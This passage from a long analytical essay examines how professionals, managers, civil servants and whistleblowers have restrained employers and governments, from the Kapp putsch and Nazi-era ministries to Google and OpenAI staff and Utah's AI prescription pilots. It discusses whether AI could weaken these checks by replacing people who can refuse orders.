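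If Larson is right, professions should hold firm when doing so protects their market and give way when they might lose a large client. The interrogation of detainees after the attacks of September 2001 is a rough test. In 2006 the AMA and the American Psychiatric Association told their members not to take part directly in interrogations. The Pentagon then said it would rather use psychologists, whose association still allowed them to take part, so one profession with a lenient code was enough for the government. The psychologists' association later commissioned an investigation by the lawyer David Hoffman, who reported in 2015 that its officials had colluded with defence officials to keep its ethical guidelines loose, partly to please the Pentagon, a very large employer of psychologists. The doctors' conduct fits Parsons's account, while the psychologists' leaders behaved much as Larson would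 have predicted.

In his later book *Professionalism*, Freidson judged that the attacks on professions threatened their privileges less than their "ethical independence", meaning their ability to resist employers who would use expert knowledge only for profit and efficiency. A profession that lost this independence could no longer restrain its employers, even if it kept its titles and fees.

### Managers and absent owners

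Until about 1835 only a handful of organisations employed more than a hundred people, according to Renn. Railways changed this. They covered distances too great for any owner to oversee, so they needed salaried managers, and they cost so much that they had to raise money from thousands of investors.

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means classed 44 per cent of the 200 largest American companies outside banking as controlled by their managers, because no shareholder or group of shareholders held enough to outvote them. These companies had 58 per cent of the total wealth of the 200. The largest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad owned about a third of one per cent of the company.

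Managers kept control through the annual vote for directors. They sent shareholders a form that handed over their votes, and most shareholders either signed it or threw it away, so managers effectively chose the people who were supposed to supervise them. Unhappy shareholders could sell their shares or pay for a rival campaign. John D. Rockefeller Jr. had to pay for one in 1929 to remove Robert Stewart, the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana, over Stewart's part in a scandal about oil leases. Rockefeller won, but he owned about 15 per cent of the company and was one of the richest men in the world.

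Berle and Means thought managers might use their freedom to enrich themselves, but they also hoped managers might become a "purely neutral technocracy" that shared out a company's income by "public policy rather than private cupidity". In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested something close to this by studying American states that had passed laws against hostile takeovers, which protected managers from their shareholders. Wages rose, especially for white-collar staff. Companies closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profits fell. Protected managers seem to have treated their staff better and avoided unpleasant decisions. Bertrand and Mullainathan did not examine whether these managers also refused to break the law.

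The sociologist Maurice Zeitlin objected in 1974 that Berle and Means had firm evidence of management control at only 22 per cent of the companies, and had presumed it at the rest. The separation of ownership from control has also narrowed since they wrote. From the 1980s, boards increasingly paid executives in shares so that they would think like owners. Many technology founders kept special shares with extra votes, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin still hold a majority of the votes at Google's parent company. Senior managers were therefore probably a weaker check on owners when AI arrived than in 1932.

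### Redesigning work to need less skill

Employers have often tried to get back the control that skilled staff took from them. Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, made this the theme of *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). An employer buys a worker's time, but a worker who alone knows how to do the job can decide how fast and how well to do it. The engineer Frederick Taylor advised managers to study the job, write down what the worker knew, plan every step in an office and hand back detailed instructions. Dividing the job also made it cheaper, because the employer no longer paid a skilled wage for its easy parts. Braverman saw the same process in office work, including computer programming.

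David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) examines a choice employers had in the late 1940s between two ways of automating metal-cutting machine tools. With record-playback, the machine recorded a skilled machinist's movements as they made one part by hand, then repeated them. With numerical control, engineers in an office wrote the movements out as instructions. The United States Air Force paid for numerical control, and industry followed. Noble argued that managers preferred it partly because it took control away from the machinists.

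The choice also made good technical sense, because the Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complex curves that a machinist could not easily cut by hand and so could not record. Noble also showed that the new machines still needed experienced people to watch over them. Braverman faced broader objections. Andrew Friedman pointed out in *Industry and Labour* (1977) that employers often give skilled staff "responsible autonomy" because they get better work that way. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane later found in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003) that computers had taken over routine tasks while American jobs shifted towards problem-solving and communication, which is nearly the opposite of what Braverman expected.

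Employers sometimes use the method Braverman described, but he was wrong about where the whole economy was heading. The overall level of skill is a poor guide to how far workers can restrain their employer, because an employer can hire more graduates every year and still take decisions away from the few people whose objections matter. In the Ehrenreichs' history of scientific management, the engineers and planners who gained the machinists' knowledge were employees too, and could refuse in their turn. If the knowledge is transferred to an AI system instead, no new group need gain leverage.

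### What staff at Google and OpenAI did with their leverage

Software engineers have mostly had to rely on scarcity, since few of them are licensed or have to sign off on work before it can go ahead. In 2017 Google took on part of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone video. The New York Times reported in April 2018 that more than 3,000 of Google's roughly 85,000 employees had signed a letter asking the company to cancel the work. About a dozen resigned, according to Gizmodo. Bloomberg later reported that nine engineers had declined to build a security feature that Google needed for more sensitive military contracts. In June Google told staff it would not renew the Maven contract, and then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

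A small minority of staff succeeded because the Pentagon contract was worth little to Google compared with its staff. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million, although some executives hoped much more would follow, and rival companies were competing fiercely for AI researchers. But the Pentagon carried on with other contractors, of which Palantir became the most important. Google's staff later lost influence. The company dismissed about 50 people in 2024 after protests against a contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

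OpenAI's staff had far more leverage in November 2023, and they used it against the board that supervised their chief executive. The non-profit board controlled the company so that it could put the public interest ahead of investors. On 17 November it dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

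Microsoft's offer made the threat believable because it gave the staff good jobs to go to. They also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion. Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, later said that people had told the staff the company would collapse without Altman, and that some employees feared retaliation if he returned. The staff may still have been right about Altman. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for OpenAI and concluded in 2024 that his conduct had not required his removal. But the board had the legal authority to dismiss him, and the staff's leverage worked as well against this lawful supervisor as it might have against an abusive owner.

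Employee action has had mixed results since then. Microsoft staff protested for more than a year against the company's work for the Israeli military, and Microsoft dismissed several of them, including some who had occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services the next month. Smith credited the newspaper's reporting, so disclosure to outsiders probably did more than the protests. In February 2026 hundreds of staff at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their companies to refuse Pentagon demands for AI that could carry out mass surveillance of Americans or kill without human oversight. Within days OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon and said the agreement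 respected those limits. How much the letter influenced the terms is unclear.

Many more workers seem to be quietly resisting AI itself. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,005 American workers by Software Finder, a website for software buyers. Half said they were actively resisting new AI tools, and 45 per cent gave fear of becoming replaceable as a reason for holding back. A 2025 survey by Writer, which sells AI to businesses, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence found that 31 per cent of employees admitted to "sabotaging" their company's AI strategy. Its examples of sabotage included refusing to use the tools. Both Software Finder and Writer have a commercial interest in the subject, and neither survey is good evidence that workers are resisting improper orders.

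Workers who resist AI can still keep some bargaining power, because an employer cannot easily replace people whose work the software has not learned. But resistance may not protect the people who matter most as a check on owners and states. In Software Finder's survey, resisters earned $65,645 on average and those who embraced AI earned $81,526, probably because managers and other senior staff are keener on AI.

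### A licence requirement loosened in stages

In most of the United States, only a doctor or another licensed clinician can prescribe medicine. That rule can restrain companies as well as protect patients. In November 2025 a federal jury convicted the founder of Done, an online clinic, of conspiring to distribute the stimulant Adderall illegally. Prosecutors said the founder had pressed clinicians to prescribe it to people who did not qualify. Some clinicians complied, but the company could not have sold the drug without them.

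Utah is now testing how much of the rule it can relax. A 2024 law set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can waive state rules for a company for up to a year at a time if the relevant regulator agrees. In January 2026 the state announced that an AI system from the start-up Doctronic would renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. At first a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second phase a doctor reviews each one soon afterwards, and in the third doctors check only a random sample. State officials told Fortune (2026) that the scheme would cut costs, prevent gaps in treatment and help rural areas that are short of doctors.

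The profession's regulators learned of the programme after it had started. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained about this and called on the state to suspend the programme immediately. It argued that every renewal requires a fresh judgement about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works. The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed, reminded them that their role was advisory, and suggested that they had sidestepped the open-meetings law by writing the letter outside an open meeting. It also argued that patients were safe because doctors were still approving every renewal. That was a fair answer about the first phase, but the board was also worried about what would follow it.

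National bodies supported the board. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to it in June to urge strong safeguards, and the American Medical Association's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* says that AI should assist doctors and not make decisions on its own. None of them could stop the trial, but their objections may have had some effect. The board now has a working group that sees new proposals before the state approves them. The state has also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list and made the test for leaving the first phase stricter, requiring 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs instead of 250 in total.

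Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the system's recommendations to renew prescriptions. This is encouraging, but the sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic.

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI system from another company, Nolla Health, issue new prescriptions. Prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The system treats only adults whose acne is not severe, and it can prescribe only approved creams and other skin treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. In the first, a doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second, the system prescribes by itself for 500 patients and a doctor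 reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors check a sample every week. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the first and last stages differently, with two doctors approving each prescription at first and a monthly check of at least a tenth of prescriptions at the end.

Every prescription carries a doctor's name and licence number at all stages. The state's contract with Nolla, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm. In the later stages, however, the doctor no longer decides each case before the patient gets the drug. The doctor can still block the whole service by withdrawing from it, which is more power than any one of many prescribers would have, but the company picks the doctor and can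 look for a more agreeable one. Pharmacists are another check in the renewal schemes because they can send any AI decision back to a doctor.

Acne cream is much less risky than Adderall, and Utah has kept controlled drugs out of all its trials. But the same method could be used well beyond these drugs. A government can weaken a licence requirement by still requiring a licensed professional's name on the form while gradually reducing how often that person has to make a decision. Federal law may limit this. Sara Gerke, a law professor who spoke to ASCO AI in Oncology, asked whether Nolla's system counts as a medical device that needs federal approval, and whether an AI tool can lawfully prescribe at all.

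The doctor in such a scheme might become what Doctorow calls an "accountability sink", a person whose job is to take the blame when a machine does harm. He described the role in a post on Pluralistic on 20 January 2026, two weeks after Utah announced its first trial. His example is a therapist who watches twenty chatbot sessions at once and cannot properly help any of the patients. Doctorow's argument that bosses are drawn to staff who never refuse starts from his observation that AI's promoters promise to replace people in fields with binding codes, such as law, accounting and teaching.

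Doctorow's argument has the same weakness as Noble's, because it infers a motive from a choice that has other explanations. Employers might automate professional work because professionals are expensive and language models are good at reading and writing, which make up much of that work. An employer that paid more for an obedient system than for the person it replaced would be better evidence, but Doctorow does not offer such a case. Employers can still end up with more obedience without wanting it. A clinic that buys software only to save money will have fewer people who can refuse to prescribe.

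## Refusing orders inside the state

Governments command the police, set the terms on which their own staff serve and write the laws that protect professionals, so an official who refuses an order faces a stronger opponent than an auditor or an engineer usually does. But officials have one advantage over company staff, because public law binds the person giving the order as well as the person receiving it.

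### Ways to disobey

An official who objects to an order can refuse openly and stay, as Walters did at the tax agency. The leader must then drop the order or remove the official, and either can be embarrassing. An official who resigns avoids carrying out the order but opens the post to someone who may obey. Delay is safer, because a slow official can blame the workload, and it works best against a leader who is distracted or about to leave office. Sabotage means pretending to cooperate while making sure the order fails.

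In *Fear* (2018), the journalist Bob Woodward reports that Gary Cohn, President Trump's chief economic adviser, took a letter off Trump's desk in 2017 to keep him from signing it. The letter would have pulled the United States out of a trade agreement with South Korea. Cohn thought this would damage national security, and he may have been right, but Trump probably had the legal power to do it, so Cohn was blocking a legitimate order that he disagreed with. He also acted in secret, so neither Trump nor the voters could judge his reasons.

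The law gives officials some help telling an unlawful order from an unwelcome one. American military law presumes that orders are lawful, and soldiers disobey at their own risk unless an order is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. Federal civil servants have more protection, because a statute forbids agencies to punish most of them for refusing an order that would require them to break the law. German officials today must raise any doubts about an order's legality with their superior, and then with the next superior up. If the second superior confirms the order, the official must carry it out and is no longer responsible for it, unless the act ordered is a crime or violates human dignity.

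All these rules work best when the illegality is obvious. A government that wants to do something of doubtful legality can usually find a lawyer to write an opinion approving it, and an official who still refuses is relying on their own reading of the law over the government's.

### Berlin in March 1920

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to cut its army to 100,000 men and disband the Freikorps, irregular units made up mostly of former soldiers. One of these was a naval brigade of about 5,000 men. According to German History in Documents and Images' *The Kapp-Lüttwitz Putsch*, the defence minister, Gustav Noske, ordered it on 29 February 1920 to dissolve, but General Walther von Lüttwitz defied him. On 13 March the brigade marched into Berlin. Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing politician from East Prussia, declared the government deposed and named himself chancellor.

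Brecht (1966), *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920 (Retrospective Account, 1966)*, is a memoir account of that morning by an official who was in the Chancellery. Noske had wanted to fight, but all but one of his generals advised against it, and Hans von Seeckt told him that the German army did not shoot at the German army. The ministers left for Dresden to avoid capture. On the way out, their press chief gave Brecht a call for a general strike, which he passed on to the newspapers. Brecht then remembered how bare the first decrees of the 1918 revolution had looked without an official stamp, so he had all the Chancellery's metal stamps brought to him and put them in his overcoat.

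Soon a man came in with two soldiers carrying hand grenades and asked whether Brecht would work for Chancellor Kapp. Brecht said he knew only Chancellor Bauer. The man pointed out that Brecht had sworn an oath to the Kaiser too, yet had then worked for Friedrich Ebert, the Social Democrat who was now president. Brecht replied that Prince Max, the constitutional chancellor in 1918, had told officials to work for Ebert. Ebert and Bauer had given no such instruction about Kapp. Brecht walked out with the stamps and later caught a train to Dresden.

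Most of the state secretaries, the top permanent officials in the ministries, also stayed loyal, and the central bank refused to pay the rebels. From 15 March the strike stopped Berlin's traffic and cut off its electricity, gas and water. On 17 March Kapp gave up.

Brecht attributes the putsch's failure equally to the "shallowness" of Kapp's plan, the workers' resistance and the state secretaries' loyalty. O'Byrne (2022), in *‘Self-Coordination’ and Its Origins*, gives the officials more credit, writing that they "in effect saved the Republic". Brecht's verdict is easier to believe, partly because he had good reason to give his own profession more credit than he did. Kapp faced striking workers and disobedient officials in the same few days, so nobody can tell whether either alone would have stopped him. They probably reinforced each other, since officials have less reason to obey a chancellor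 who cannot keep the electricity running.

Some officers and officials behaved less well. Seeckt's refusal to use troops was also a professional's refusal, but it left the elected government to flee. In Dresden, General Märcker would not work with Kapp but would not back Ebert unconditionally. Otto Meissner, an official in Ebert's office, drove out of Berlin with letters of recommendation from both sides and showed whichever suited the people who stopped his car. He later ran the president's office for Paul von Hindenburg and then for Hitler.

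### The same ministries in 1933

President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. Four weeks later Marinus van der Lubbe, a Dutch anarcho-syndicalist, set fire to the Reichstag, the parliament building. Hitler told his cabinet that he wanted van der Lubbe executed. Arson carried only a prison sentence, so the interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, proposed a law that would introduce the death penalty for it and apply retroactively.

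O'Byrne reports that Franz Schlegelberger, the state secretary in the justice ministry, told Hitler the proposal was beneath a civilised nation. Schlegelberger cited the principle that nobody should suffer a punishment that the law did not provide for when they acted, and said only Russia, China and a few small Swiss cantons rejected it. By the middle of March he and his colleagues had dropped their objections. On 21 March he presented two decrees, one setting penalties, up to death, for harming the government or its reputation, and the other creating special courts. On 24 March he presented the draft law, which he and his team had written, and the state put van der Lubbe to death the following January.

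The Enabling Act, also dated 24 March, let the cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. By the end of March a retroactive death penalty had become legal in Germany, although it broke one of the oldest rules of criminal justice. Because the people giving the orders also made the law, an official who asked only whether an order was lawful had no grounds left to refuse it.

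The biggest difference from 1920 was probably the way Hitler took office, as Brecht also thought. Kapp had rebelled against the constitutional president, whereas in 1933 the president chose the new chancellor. Brecht believed that most ministry officials supported the president both times. Johannes Krohn, a senior official in the labour ministry, said after the war that the change of government had happened "in a way foreseen by the Weimar constitution" and resembled many others he had served through.

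Hitler's lawful appointment also made refusal harder in practice. The officials who refused Kapp in 1920 were obeying the lawful government. Brecht could take a train to join it, and it had work for him when he arrived. In 1933 there was no other government to obey, so anyone who refused acted alone and against every superior.

Hitler's government also removed likely resisters. Brecht, who by then represented Prussia in the upper house, publicly reminded Hitler of his duty to the constitution on 2 February and lost his post within days. A law of 7 April let ministers dismiss Jews and political opponents throughout the civil service. Schlegelberger had changed his mind before that law, so it cannot explain the change, although fear of a purge may have contributed.

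The ministries also helped because they were competing with Nazi party bodies for power. In March 1933 gangs of Nazi paramilitaries were entering factories and throwing out the elected leaders of works councils, the bodies that represented employees. Krohn drafted a law that let state authorities remove council members who acted "in ways hostile to the state". O'Byrne argues that the labour ministry accepted the purge but wanted to control it. The justice ministry similarly feared losing its powers to party bodies. Officials in both ministries had some leverage because the government still needed people who could draft laws competently, and they used it to protect their ministries' powers.

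O'Byrne argues more broadly that ministries habitually adapt to new rulers. In the autumn of 1918, officials loyal to the Kaiser drafted the reforms that took away his powers. Theodor Lewald and his team at the interior office wrote the decisive constitutional amendments in a single day, and Lewald later helped draft the constitution of the republic. O'Byrne draws on the sociologist Stefan Kühl, who holds that organisations use pay, status and job satisfaction to get people to do what is required, whatever they believe. On this view, objections like Schlegelberger's are an ordinary stage in adapting to a new ruler.

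Habit cannot be the whole explanation, because senior officials refused to adapt in 1920 even though Kapp promised the kind of authoritarian government that most of them supposedly wanted. They seem to have followed whoever took office by a procedure they recognised, which would account for all three episodes. O'Byrne's claim that their beliefs mattered little is less persuasive. Schlegelberger and Krohn both held conservative, anti-republican views, and a study of a few senior officials cannot show how much those views helped them adapt.

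Schlegelberger went on to run the justice ministry in 1941 and 1942. In April 1941 he called senior judges and prosecutors together to hear about the secret killing of disabled people, and none of them objected. Lothar Kreyssig, a judge in Brandenburg, had tried to stop the killings the year before by forbidding hospitals to move his wards. He survived, and the ministry eventually retired him on a pension, but almost no one else refused as he did.

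At his trial in Nuremberg in 1947, Schlegelberger argued that a worse man would have replaced him if he had resigned. The judges rejected this and sentenced him to life in prison. His successor, Otto Thierack, was worse, but an official could use the same argument to excuse almost anything as long as someone more brutal was available to replace him.

### When the next in line obeys

Schlegelberger's excuse was a poor one, but it rested on a real difficulty, which is that an official who refuses an order can be replaced by one who will carry it out. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his Attorney General, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the Watergate special prosecutor, who was demanding recordings of Nixon's conversations. Richardson had promised the Senate that he would remove Cox only for "extraordinary improprieties", and a Justice Department regulation set the same limit.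 On Saturday 20 October Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. The third in line, Solicitor General Robert Bork, dismissed Cox that evening.

In what newspapers called the Saturday Night Massacre, the department's two most senior officials refused the order, which delayed it by a few hours. Bork believed the president had the power to give the order and had planned to carry it out and then resign. Richardson and Ruckelshaus urged him to stay because they feared the department would have no leaders left.

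An order that needs only one signature is very hard to block in this way. Suppose that each person asked in turn to sign has a 70 per cent chance of refusing, regardless of what the others do. Three people in a row would all refuse about a third of the time, and ten would all refuse less than 3 per cent of the time. Kapp, by contrast, needed thousands of officials to cooperate every day, so he could not get the ministries to work by finding one willing man.

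After Nixon had Cox fired, hundreds of thousands of telegrams reached Washington and members of the House introduced resolutions to impeach him. Within three days he agreed to hand over the tapes that Cox had wanted. Cox's staff stayed in their jobs, and the next special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, took over their work. In November a federal judge ruled that the dismissal had been illegal. The Supreme Court ordered Nixon to surrender more tapes in July 1974, and he resigned in August. Richardson and Ruckelshaus's refusal to fire Cox mattered because Congress, the courts and the public responded to it.

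### Evidence from larger samples

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent. Chenoweth and Stephan also recorded whether the security forces defected, counting only large and systematic failures to carry out orders. They did so in about half of the successful nonviolent campaigns and about a third of the successful violent ones, and defections were more likely in larger campaigns.

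This is good evidence that rulers are in danger when the people who carry out their orders stop doing so. It is weaker evidence that defection causes rulers to fall, because soldiers may desert a government when they can see that it is about to lose. About half of the successful nonviolent campaigns also won without defection. The soldiers and police in these cases were mostly responding to crowds in the street, so we can learn little from the data about whether office officials will refuse orders before any crowd appears.

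Bryn Rosenfeld's *The Autocratic Middle Class* (2020) gives some reason to doubt it. Rosenfeld argues that whether a growing middle class demands democracy, as political scientists have often expected, depends on who employs it. Using surveys from formerly communist countries, with closer studies of Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan, Rosenfeld found that middle-class people in state jobs supported democracy less than similar people in private ones. Rosenfeld also compared people interviewed at Russia's 2011 and 2012 protests against election fraud with samples of the wider population, and found that middle-class people who worked for the state were less likely to have joined in.

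People who already liked the government may have chosen to work for it, and survey comparisons cannot completely rule this out. But Rosenfeld's explanation fits the logic of bargaining. Someone whose salary, benefits and career all come from the state has poor alternatives, and so has more to lose by defying it. Still, attitudes to democracy do not reliably predict whether officials will obey an order. Many of the German officials who refused to work for Kapp disliked the republic they were protecting.

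American officials also tend to stay and serve presidents they did not vote for. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), the economists Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. They found no wave of departures from the civil service when the presidency changed parties. But the contracts that procurement officers oversaw ran further over budget when the president was from the opposing party. Spenkuch and colleagues attribute this to low morale, though a president who sees only the overruns might reasonably suspect deliberate obstruction.

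### The democratic objection

Unlike a president, a procurement officer can't be voted out of office. If officials can block what an elected leader wants, they have a power that no election gave them, and they may use it for their own politics or comfort. The objection applies equally when officials mean well. Cohn was trying to protect the country, but he was blocking a president whom the voters had chosen.

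Max Weber's lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) gives the classic account of what an official should do when they think an order is wrong. The official should object, but if the superior insists, they should carry out the order as conscientiously as if they agreed with it. The politician should take personal responsibility for the result. Weber thought the whole machinery of government would fall apart without this discipline. Elsewhere, though, he warned that officials' expertise and secrecy let them dominate ministers, who were amateurs by comparison.

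Schlegelberger followed Weber's advice almost exactly. He objected, and when Hitler insisted, he wrote the law. Weber himself had observed that a bureaucracy will work for anyone who gains control of it, including an invading army. His rule therefore needs a limit, and the obvious one is the law. An official who refuses an unlawful order is upholding a law made by elected legislators, not replacing the voters' choice with a private preference. This argument defends Walters but not Cohn. It would not have helped anyone in Germany after March 1933, which is why the exception for human dignity in German law today is so important.

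Jennifer Nou, an American law professor, looks at how officials resist as well as why. *Civil Servant Disobedience* (2019) compares officials' open defiance of an order with civil disobedience, in which people break a law in public and accept the punishment. When officials act openly, legislators, courts and voters can judge between them and the leader. Cohn would fail this test of openness, and Brecht would mostly pass it, although he hid the stamps in his overcoat.

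Open defiance is hard for officials, however, because it rules out quiet delay, which is safer for them and probably much more common. It also works only while it does the leader some harm. A leader who can dismiss every defiant official without giving a reason will soon have removed them all.

### The United States in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the Justice Department ordered Danielle Sassoon, the acting United States attorney in Manhattan, to drop corruption charges against the mayor of New York, Eric Adams. Sassoon, a conservative who had clerked for Justice Antonin Scalia, believed that the department was trading the case for the mayor's help with immigration enforcement, which Adams's lawyers denied. She refused and resigned. Several officials in Washington also resigned when the department asked them to drop the case instead, but it found a lawyer willing to sign the motion and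 filed it the next day. The department wanted to be able to bring the charges again, but in April the judge, Dale Ho, dismissed them permanently so that the government could not use them as leverage over Adams.

The law professor Rudesill, in *Executive Autocracy Versus Professional Ethics*, sees such resignations as a sign that the president's demands now conflict with lawyers' duties to tell the truth and refuse to take part in wrongdoing. He argues that the administration wants to exempt government service from professional ethics altogether. Rudesill is a fierce critic of the administration, and much of his argument is interpretation. But the Sassoon case is hard to explain as partisan obstruction, since it involved a conservative prosecutor and a Democratic mayor.

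The resignations of at least six federal prosecutors in Minnesota in January 2026 were harder to interpret. An immigration officer had shot and killed a woman named Renee Good in Minneapolis, and CBS News' *At least 6 Minnesota federal prosecutors resign amid pressure* reports that prosecutors were under pressure to treat the case as an assault on the officer. The New York Times reported that one of those who resigned, Joseph Thompson, did so after senior officials pressed for a criminal investigation of Good's widow. But none of the resignation emails gave a reason, according to the Sahan Journal, a Minnesota news site. Ford (2026) reports in *Minnesota*, for the German broadcaster DW, that the Justice Department denied the departures had anything to do with the shooting. It is easy for the government to offer its own explanation when prosecutors resign without giving one.

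The Minnesota office did lose knowledge that the department could not easily replace. Mark Osler, a former federal prosecutor, pointed out that a trained prosecutor has impressions that no transcript contains, such as how strong a particular witness is (ABA Journal's *Who left Minnesota US attorney's office, and what does it mean*). This loss gives the prosecutors' refusal power, but it affects every case they were handling, including cases nobody objected to.

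The administration has also removed people whose job is to check others. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. A federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful, but she did not reinstate the inspectors because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again.

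In February 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, removed the top lawyers of the army and the air force and said he did not want military lawyers to be roadblocks. By November he had dismissed 17 generals and admirals, by Rudesill's count. Rudesill argues that the dismissals have made the traditional threat of resignation meaningless, since a leader who wants senior officers gone will not mind if they leave. From September the military carried out lethal strikes on boats that the government said were carrying drugs. Rudesill and many other lawyers consider the strikes illegal, though nobody can show that the dismissed lawyers would have prevented them.

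Beyond individual dismissals like these, a new employment category called Schedule Policy/Career changes the rules for thousands of career officials whose work influences policy. Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains that these officials lose the right to notice of dismissal and to appeal to an independent board. They also fall outside the statute on prohibited personnel practices, which protects employees who refuse to break the law. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule* reports that the new rule requires each agency to set up its own process for hearing whistleblowers' claims of retaliation. Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, says the protections remain, but the agency hearing a complaint would be the one that had punished the official.

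The White House's executive order of 3 June 2026, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, defends the change as "essential to protecting democratic self-government by an elected President". It cites figures showing that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believe they could remove a serious underperformer. The Office of Personnel Management adds that agencies need to be able to dismiss employees who bring partisanship into their work. These are real problems that justify a faster way to dismiss people for misconduct, but they do not explain why an official who refuses to break the law should lose an independent hearing.

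The June order moved about 8,000 employees into the new category, far fewer than the 50,000 the government had first estimated (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will*, 2026). In *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, Bednar (2026) found more than 4,800 positions on the list, across 54 agencies. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees the other agencies' spending, listed 137 positions from a staff of 518, while the Department of Agriculture listed 81 from a staff of more than 74,000. Most of the titles are managerial, though the list also includes lawyers, physicians and epidemiologists. Bednar thinks the government started small to improve its chances in court and will add more positions later.

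Eight thousand managers are a tiny part of the federal workforce, but orders reach everyone else through managers like them. A junior lawyer who refuses an order usually needs a supervisor willing to defend the refusal. If the president can dismiss that supervisor at will, the junior lawyer has less protection, even though the lawyer's own legal rights are unchanged.

The Supreme Court may further weaken civil servants' protection from dismissal. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it held by six votes to three that Congress cannot stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, overruling a 1935 precedent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the decision did not settle whether the president can directly remove lower-ranking officers, and it may have implications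 for ordinary civil servants' job protections. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and noted that it made no exception for the civil service. If the Court applied the same reasoning to career officials, Congress could not restore their protections by passing a law. But on the same day the Court upheld protections for Federal Reserve governors, so it does not regard every limit on dismissal as unconstitutional.

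Lower courts have sometimes ruled the other way. The government had asked job applicants to name one of Trump's executive orders and explain how they would advance it. On 11 September 2026 a federal judge, George O'Toole, blocked the question for most federal jobs, ruling that it probably violated freedom of speech, according to AFGE, a federal employees' union that brought the case. Such screening could weaken the check more than dismissals would, because a government that hires only supporters will meet few refusals, however well the law protects people who refuse.

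### How far the historical premise holds for states

Officials have used their power against abuse often enough to matter, but mostly under favourable conditions. In 1920 Kapp had no lawful claim to office and needed thousands of people to cooperate, and those people could still obey a legitimate government. Rulers who take office lawfully usually face much less resistance. They can choose who gets the order, replace those who refuse and, if they control the legislature, change the law that made the order illegitimate. Officials serving such rulers have more often delayed or exposed abuses than prevented them. Their actions still helped bring down Nixon and, in the Adams case, gave a judge grounds to limit what the government could do.

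These cases leave out the orders that leaders never gave because they expected officials to refuse. That deterrent depends heavily on how hard officials are to replace. Dismissal at will makes replacing them easier, and so would software that could do their work. Officials are therefore a limited check on the state. They can often make an abuse slower, harder to carry out and more visible, but they have rarely stopped a lawfully appointed ruler without help from courts, legislators or the public.

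## Whistleblowing

Staff who cannot stop an abuse may still be able to report it to someone who can. This takes much less power than refusing an order, because one person with the right documents can do it while everyone else obeys. But people who see wrongdoing often keep quiet for years, and disclosures can fail.

### What a disclosure needs

To expose wrongdoing, a person needs access to the facts and enough skill to recognize what is wrong. Much corporate fraud looks like ordinary paperwork. A clerk who records a telephone company's running costs as new equipment may notice nothing, while an accountant would see that the entry inflates the year's profit. The person also needs to tell someone with the power and will to act. Because employers often punish people who speak up, a whistleblower needs either protection or a readiness to accept the punishment.

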